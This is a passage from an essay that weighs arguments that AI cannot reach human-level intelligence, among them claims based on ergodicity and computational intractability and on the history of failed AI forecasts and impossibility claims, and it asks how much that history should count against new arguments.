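Landgrebe and Smith start from the idea that a computer can reproduce something's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate mathematical model of it. They describe human beings and their surroundings as complex systems, which mathematics can model only partly and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence. They accept that the mind is physical. Faster hardware wouldn't change their view, because they think nobody will ever have an adequate model to run on it.

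The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

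½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, so that player's wealth typically changes each round by a factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

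Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces the average error on past examples, and the theory behind it assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so future examples never come from the same distribution, and good results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance". That is correct if the distribution changes, but a system without a guarantee may still succeed, and people have no such guarantee either.

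Peters's bet also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model. Two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a program that learned them could make money by staking only a quarter of its wealth each round. A win would then multiply its wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so the typical factor would be √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, a gain of about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, they need a reason other than non-ergodicity why those systems can't be modelled.

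### Does a machine need the whole model?

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a 2022 book, where they claimed that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. The computer scientist William Rapaport replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means producing the same outputs by any method. He thinks AI needs only simulation, and only well enough to come within the range of human ability. When Landgrebe and Smith demanded that self-driving cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof, Rapaport pointed out that human drivers don't have it. He also objected that they ruled out only the kinds of mathematical model that people already know about.

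The 2026 paper argues that partial models are not enough, because brain disease and intoxication disturb only part of the brain's working yet seriously harm thought. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but another kind of system may not need the same ones, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. But no brain contains a complete model of the world, so by their own account a system can cope with the world without one.

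A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that because the brain is physical, a computer could in principle simulate it particle by particle. They reply that somebody would first have to measure the state of about 10²⁶ particles. That makes the simulation impractical, but engineers built today's language models without measuring anyone's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models, so the question is how far partial models can go. They have underestimated them before. In an earlier paper they argued that AI models could not emulate dialogue because speakers' intentions keep changing, but judges have since mistaken GPT-4.5 for a human in most of their conversations with it. This is a problem for their position because their book calls mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI".

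They reply that tests overstate what models can do. OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular programming test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because their training data included them. Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

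Landgrebe and Smith propose a better kind of test, with constantly renewed problems that developers can't train on, and predict that machines will fail to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the newly generated planning problems even when random strings replaced the names. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that those problems had fixed rules, and that they mean situations in which the rules change. That would be a more interesting test, but they would have to say how much the rules change and what score would prove them wrong.

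### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept much that Landgrebe and Smith deny. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, that different mechanisms can carry out the same computation, and that a program that behaves like a person exists. But they argue that finding this program by learning would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She also has perfect data, consisting of situations paired with things people might do in them. She needs a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does better than chance:

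Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 2 of 100 possible behaviours are humanlike, a random guess is humanlike 2% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she trains a program.

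The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable, on the usual assumption that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution.

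Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, train several programs, and try them on new strings. If any program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, a perfect program probably wouldn't exist. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so she has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The strings and labels can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns unrelated to human behaviour. Ingenia's method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those patterns. The contradiction arises only if her method must learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can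 do that.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with photographs and their labels. The proof works just as well, so it would also show that a computer can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Networks succeed with photographs because photographs have a lot of structure and the networks' design suits it. Human behaviour has structure too, but the proof never uses it.

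Van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a lower bound on the real difficulty, although they call it one. They made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and an easy target, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on every pattern.

One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. Human behaviour would then include something unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that the training data might include the intermediate steps, or a program for the procedure, which would make learning much easier. A machine that failed without such help would also be no worse than a person, because people can't work out these procedures from examples either.

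Guerzhoy (2026) raises another difficulty for arguments of this type. Evolution produced creatures that use language, so if producing them were intractable, either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or something extremely improbable happened on Earth. Evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so this objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it does count against the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that their result covers any means of producing such a system.

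Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, which is hard to believe. A random string of a hundred characters is nearly always gibberish, while a chatbot nearly always writes something a person might have written. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out this performance at the lengths people use. Van Rooij and colleagues expect careful testing to reveal the difference, and tell anyone who finds an AI very humanlike that they are "not testing it critically enough", so it's unclear what result would count against their claim.

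Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. It may still be very hard, but this proof gives no reason to think so.

### Hammers and strings

The redescription fallacy is a simpler mistake and probably a more common one. People commit it when they conclude that a system lacks an ability because it can be described in unimpressive terms. Millière and Buckner give the example of arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The same reasoning would imply that people can't think, because a brain is only a collection of firing neurons.

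The argument becomes valid if somebody shows that the kind of system it describes can't do the task. Minsky and Papert did this for the perceptron with their theorem about parity. No such proof supports the argument that a language model "only predicts the next token". Millière and Buckner add that a model's design, size, training goal and data often can't settle such questions. Researchers also have to test what the trained model does and examine what happens inside it.

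There is also no obvious reason to stop at tokens when describing what a language model does. In their earlier comparison of language models with Play-Doh, Grzankowski and colleagues pointed out that one could also call the model a mere number-cruncher. Few people do, because that description leaves out what the numbers are for. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the token-level description to the view that evolution is only about genes, which leaves out the organisms that live or die.

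### When debunking works

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of arguing that language models have no minds. Two of its four writers work at Google. The paper is about beliefs and experiences, but critics use the same two arguments to deny that models have certain capabilities, and much of the analysis applies there too.

One argument is that a model that really had an ability wouldn't fail on small variations of a task it can do. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be evidence that the ability is missing, and that a bad enough pattern could be strong evidence. But a single failure may have another cause. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on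 the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

The other argument explains a model's behaviour by how it was made. One version is that a model isn't reasoning because it is only predicting the next token. This works only if prediction and reasoning are competing explanations and prediction is the better one. Often they are compatible. For example, correctly continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction and an exercise in logic.

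The debunking explanation, that a model only predicts the next token, also gives no basis for expecting the model to succeed or fail. A critic may predict that a model will fail when someone rewords a question, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this prediction comes from a more specific idea, that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general ability.

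They concede one important case to the debunkers. When a model produces sentences about having feelings, its training could plausibly explain them completely, because it learned from an enormous number of people describing their own feelings. It would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

The same reasoning applies to capability when imitation alone could produce the output. For example, the text "I have checked my answer" in a model's output may just imitate what people usually write at that point. But imitation is a much weaker explanation of a correct 200-step plan for a new problem, because the model had no copy of the plan to imitate.

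### What makes a mechanism-based argument informative

An informative argument, as with world models, defines M so that researchers can look for it without first testing C. Several other features matter as well:

- It derives "C requires M" from the task, or from an experiment in which removing M makes systems fail.
- It specifies the system, including its training and tools, and the size of problem at which it should fail.
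- It predicts a pattern of failure that would be surprising if engineers simply hadn't finished the job.
- It says what change should remove the failure. If the change works, this supports the diagnosis, and if it doesn't, the critic has learned something too.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star argument comes closest to having all of these. They derived the failure from the task, found it at the step they expected, and removed it by reversing the answers. But the argument covers only models that are trained on answers alone and write no intermediate steps, which leaves out the reasoning models that most people want to know about.

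## How much should a record of failed claims lower trust in a new one?

Few arguments about what AI can't do come with a test as good as the path-star experiment, and most people can't check a claim about circuits or training methods themselves, so they may judge a new argument by how the old ones turned out. To do that well, they also need to know how often people make such arguments when the capability really is out of reach, which a list of failures doesn't show.

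### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that some task is permanently beyond language models, and then a researcher publishes an argument that they will never do it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(out of reach | argument) = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Here a is the probability that somebody makes such an argument if the task is out of reach, and b is the probability if it isn't. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the answer is 0.27/0.69, or 39%. If b is only 0.1, it is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the answer depends heavily on b. An argument is weak evidence if people readily make similar arguments about tasks that machines can do.

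The record helps us estimate b, because we can count how many of the tasks machines have mastered were once declared impossible. We can't estimate a the same way, because we know of hardly any tasks that are out of reach for machines.

If people make such arguments equally often about tasks within reach and tasks out of reach, the chance stays at 30%. So a bad record can make an argument worthless without making it evidence for the opposite. The chance would fall below 30% only if these arguments were more common about tasks within reach. That is possible, since people rarely argue that machines can't do something until somebody seems close to doing it.

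Critics can also be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to. The philosopher Peter Lewis made a similar point about scientific theories. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with numbers that can also be applied to machines. Suppose machines can't do 20 of 1,000 tasks. Critics argue that all 20 are out of reach, and say the same of 5% of the other 980, which is 49. They are wrong in 49 of 69 cases, or 71% of the time. Yet hearing them argue that a task is out of reach should raise your estimate that it is from 2% to 29%.

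### The same cases, counted twice

It is also hard to count the failures fairly. A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted by a single success but confirmed only by a proof. Without proofs, a list of settled claims will therefore contain only failures, however good the critics were.

People also forget denials that turned out well. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks run on ordinary digital computers. Two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks within a decade or two, and he was right. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes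 both remarks. He also discusses a 1961 book by a librarian, Mortimer Taube, who argued that Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found the book so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters. People forget bad arguments as well as good ones, so the famous cases aren't a fair sample of either.

The failure rate also depends on what kind of claim you are counting. Here are six claims from earlier sections, each read in two ways:

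| Claim | If it was about any machine | If it was about the design the critic had examined |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel: no high-quality automatic translation | failed | held for programs built on dictionaries and grammars |
| Dreyfus: computers can't handle everyday language | failed | held for hand-written rules |
| Dreyfus: computers can play chess only to a small extent | failed | failed, because Deep Blue won by counting out |
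| Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | failed | failed, for the same reason |
| LeCun: text can't teach a machine about the pushed table | failed | failed |
| Kambhampati: language models can't plan | failed | held, on disguised problems, for models that don't reason at length |

On the first reading all six claims failed, and on the second only three did. The first reading is unfair to LeCun and Kambhampati, who never said that no machine could do these things. A new claim about next-token prediction should be judged on the second reading, on which critics have a much better record. But a claim that holds only for a design that engineers have since replaced isn't much use as a forecast.

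Six hand-picked cases can't give a reliable failure rate, and these six aren't independent. Deep Blue refuted both chess claims in one match. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both made the mistake of assuming that somebody would have to write down what people know.

### Forecasts that were too early

People who promised thinking machines have a bad record too. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech that he had prepared with Allen Newell, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text. It made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes:

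- A computer would be world chess champion. This took forty years.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. This took 39 years if a 1996 proof in algebra was important enough, and nearly seventy if only the results of 2026 count.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It's hard to say when this came true, or whether it has.
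- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Psychologists still don't usually write their theories as programs.

Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people often state long-range forecasts too vaguely for anyone to score them, and the music prediction is an example.

Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. AGIRecord, a website of missed predictions, lists it with a 1965 book as the source, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, but it failed on either date. Muehlhauser thinks the forecast is less bold in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. This isn't much of a defence, because comparative advantage depends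 on relative productivity, and people would have one somewhere even if machines did every job better.

The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his forecast for artificial intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. A well-known forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

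Most researchers were more cautious than Simon or Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away, and 27% expected them within twenty. Fifty years have now passed, so everyone who predicted fifty years or less was wrong, unless today's models already count as human-level.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 forecasts and found that people most often expected AI in 15 to 25 years and that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts reported that the second finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how people arrived at their forecasts, and some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. They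 accepted the correction. The preference for dates a couple of decades away still held afterward, at least among AI researchers and futurists. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a related collection came from three groups, so these cases overlap as well.

More recently, forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Musk's guess about 2025 was too early, but most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes that he was badly wrong to dismiss worries about advanced AI in 2015, when he was a journalist. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, a figure Matthews now expects to be $650–700 billion. But he chose his examples after seeing how they came out, as people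 also do when they list sceptics' failures.

### Do the two records cancel?

The enthusiasts' failed predictions and the critics' failed impossibility claims mostly concern different questions. Simon, an enthusiast, was wrong about when computers would master chess, while Bar-Hillel, a critic, was wrong about whether they could ever translate well. A reader could conclude from both records that machines will probably do a given task eventually, but later than enthusiasts expect. If a critic says that no language model will reach general intelligence by 2030, the claim is about timing, so the enthusiasts' record matters more, and it supports the critic. The surprises of 2022 and 2023 weakened that support.

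People who thought the design in front of them would be enough also have a poor record. Simon and Newell expected programs that used rules of thumb to handle, in time, the whole range of problems that people work on. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt expected devices like his perceptron to eventually form concepts and translate languages. Rules of thumb never got that far, and neural networks got there only after decades of changes to their depth, size and training. This part of the history helps today's critics most, but it isn't decisive, because language models can already do far more than either of those designs ever did.

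Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) used the history more directly in the sceptics' favour. He saw a pattern of dramatic success, philosophical criticism and then difficulty or stagnation, which began in 1958, again in 1988 and a third time in 2018. Two completed rounds are very few to base a cycle on, and the dates don't fit well. Chauvet places Dreyfus's attack in 1958, but it appeared in 1965. The pattern also implied stagnation soon after 2018, but GPT-3 came out in 2020.

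### Successful theories that were false

The case for distrusting a new impossibility claim because old ones failed has the same form as an argument that philosophers of science have long debated. The argument, called the pessimistic induction, is that today's successful theories are probably false because many past ones were. Many readers took Larry Laudan to be arguing this in 1981, when he listed theories that had been successful in their day but turned out to be false, such as the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a special substance. He estimated that for every successful theory whose terms we still think refer to real things, there had been half a dozen whose terms didn't.

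One reply is that Laudan hand-picked his examples. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, chose 40 at random and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them and still accepted 72%. His sources may have favoured theories that people still use, but the gap between his figure and Laudan's shows how much the choice of sample matters. A similar test for AI would need a list of impossibility claims compiled without regard to how they turned out.

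Ludwig Fahrbach replied instead that the failures are old. Science has grown so fast that the theories on such lists come from the first 5% or so of all scientific work. Brad Wray answered that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same, and that many of their theories were later rejected. His answer also applies to critics who say that today's arguments are better than those of the 1960s. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people at different times may not be equally justified in making such a claim. To find out, we have to look at the evidence for the particular theory.

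An argument by P. Kyle Stanford fits the AI cases more closely. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) gives Stanford's example of Darwin, who thought parents' features directly caused their offspring's features. It didn't occur to him that inherited material might cause both. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

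Critics of AI take the same risk when they conclude that a capability requires some mechanism because they can't think of another way to get it. Bar-Hillel, for instance, didn't consider a machine that could learn facts from ordinary text.

Ruhmkorff objects that people's record of missing alternatives doesn't show that there is one to find now. Stanford also studied only theories that scientists later replaced, so he was bound to find overlooked rivals. Other philosophers add that a whole field, given time, finds alternatives that individuals miss. This suggests giving little weight to one critic's failure to imagine a solution, and more to a long failure by thousands of engineers to find one.

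In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi applies Stanford's reasoning to philosophy, where it would undermine Stanford's own position. Similarly, anyone who distrusts sceptics because arguments about AI usually fail should also distrust arguments that AI will succeed.

### Stars, aeroplanes and perpetual motion

In the 1830s the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn what the stars are made of. About thirty years later astronomers were identifying the elements in them from dark lines in the spectrum of their light. In 1823 the researchers Prévost and Dumas, who had failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood, wrote that it was almost certain nobody ever would. Within forty years chemists had isolated that substance, haemoglobin. Both predictions were based on the lack of a known method.

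The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a better argument around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. He claimed, partly on geometrical grounds, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. This is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so flying about 41% faster makes up the difference, and the geometry didn't rule out building a machine that fast.

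The claim that perpetual motion is impossible, by contrast, has held up. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since. Suppose an inventor designs a wheel that falling weights should keep turning. A one-kilogram weight releases 9.8 joules when it falls a metre, and lifting it back takes 9.8 joules plus whatever friction uses up. Conservation of energy, which physicists first stated in general form in the 1840s, applies equally to wheels, magnets and pumps, so a cleverer design can't help.

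Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity is like this, because it covers every possible choice of weights in the machines it describes. Most arguments against language models are more like Newcomb's. They may be based on a real limit, but they also depend on engineers not finding a way around it. For example, a transformer can compute only so much in a single pass, but engineers got around that limit with chain of thought.

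### Evidence that is out of date

Some new arguments also rely on failures that newer models no longer have. Bowman warned other language researchers about this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). One example is a reading test that Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered in 2017 in ways that fooled computers but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on it, but in 2020 researchers still cited the old result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

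Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018. On one set of pronoun questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Some tests consist entirely of questions that a particular model got wrong, so that model scores zero by design. Marcus's lists of failures had a similar problem.

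Bowman agreed that hype is harmful, but thought understating what models can do is also dangerous. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. People who underestimate current models will also be less prepared for stronger ones.

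### Judging the argument itself

Some philosophers would give the record hardly any weight. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, points out that nobody would ask a modern astronomer to doubt that the planets orbit the sun just because Ptolemy put the earth at the centre. The evidence about the planets is far stronger than any generalisation about astronomers. Norton thinks past failures are at most a reason to examine the present evidence more carefully.

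The example with made-up numbers supports him. Suppose that hearing the argument has raised your estimate from 30% to 39%, and that the critic then predicts a specific, surprising failure that has an 80% chance of appearing if the critic is right and a 20% chance otherwise. Your estimate should rise to 72% if the failure appears and fall to 14% if it doesn't. One good test can therefore matter more than the whole record of such arguments.

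Norton also cites Elay Shech, who found no common factor across the history of science that would justify projecting its failures onto present theories. But several of the failed claims about AI share the assumption that a task can only be done the way people do it. Their failure justifies some suspicion of a new argument that makes the same assumption, but much less suspicion of one based on what the task itself requires.

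But readers can misjudge an argument's merits, and the failed arguments often looked good at the time. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 paper, but after reading it he thought its criticisms of the programs of the day were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed he would have found it compelling in 1965. A reader convinced by the paper then could easily have accepted its mistaken forecast about all digital computers as well.
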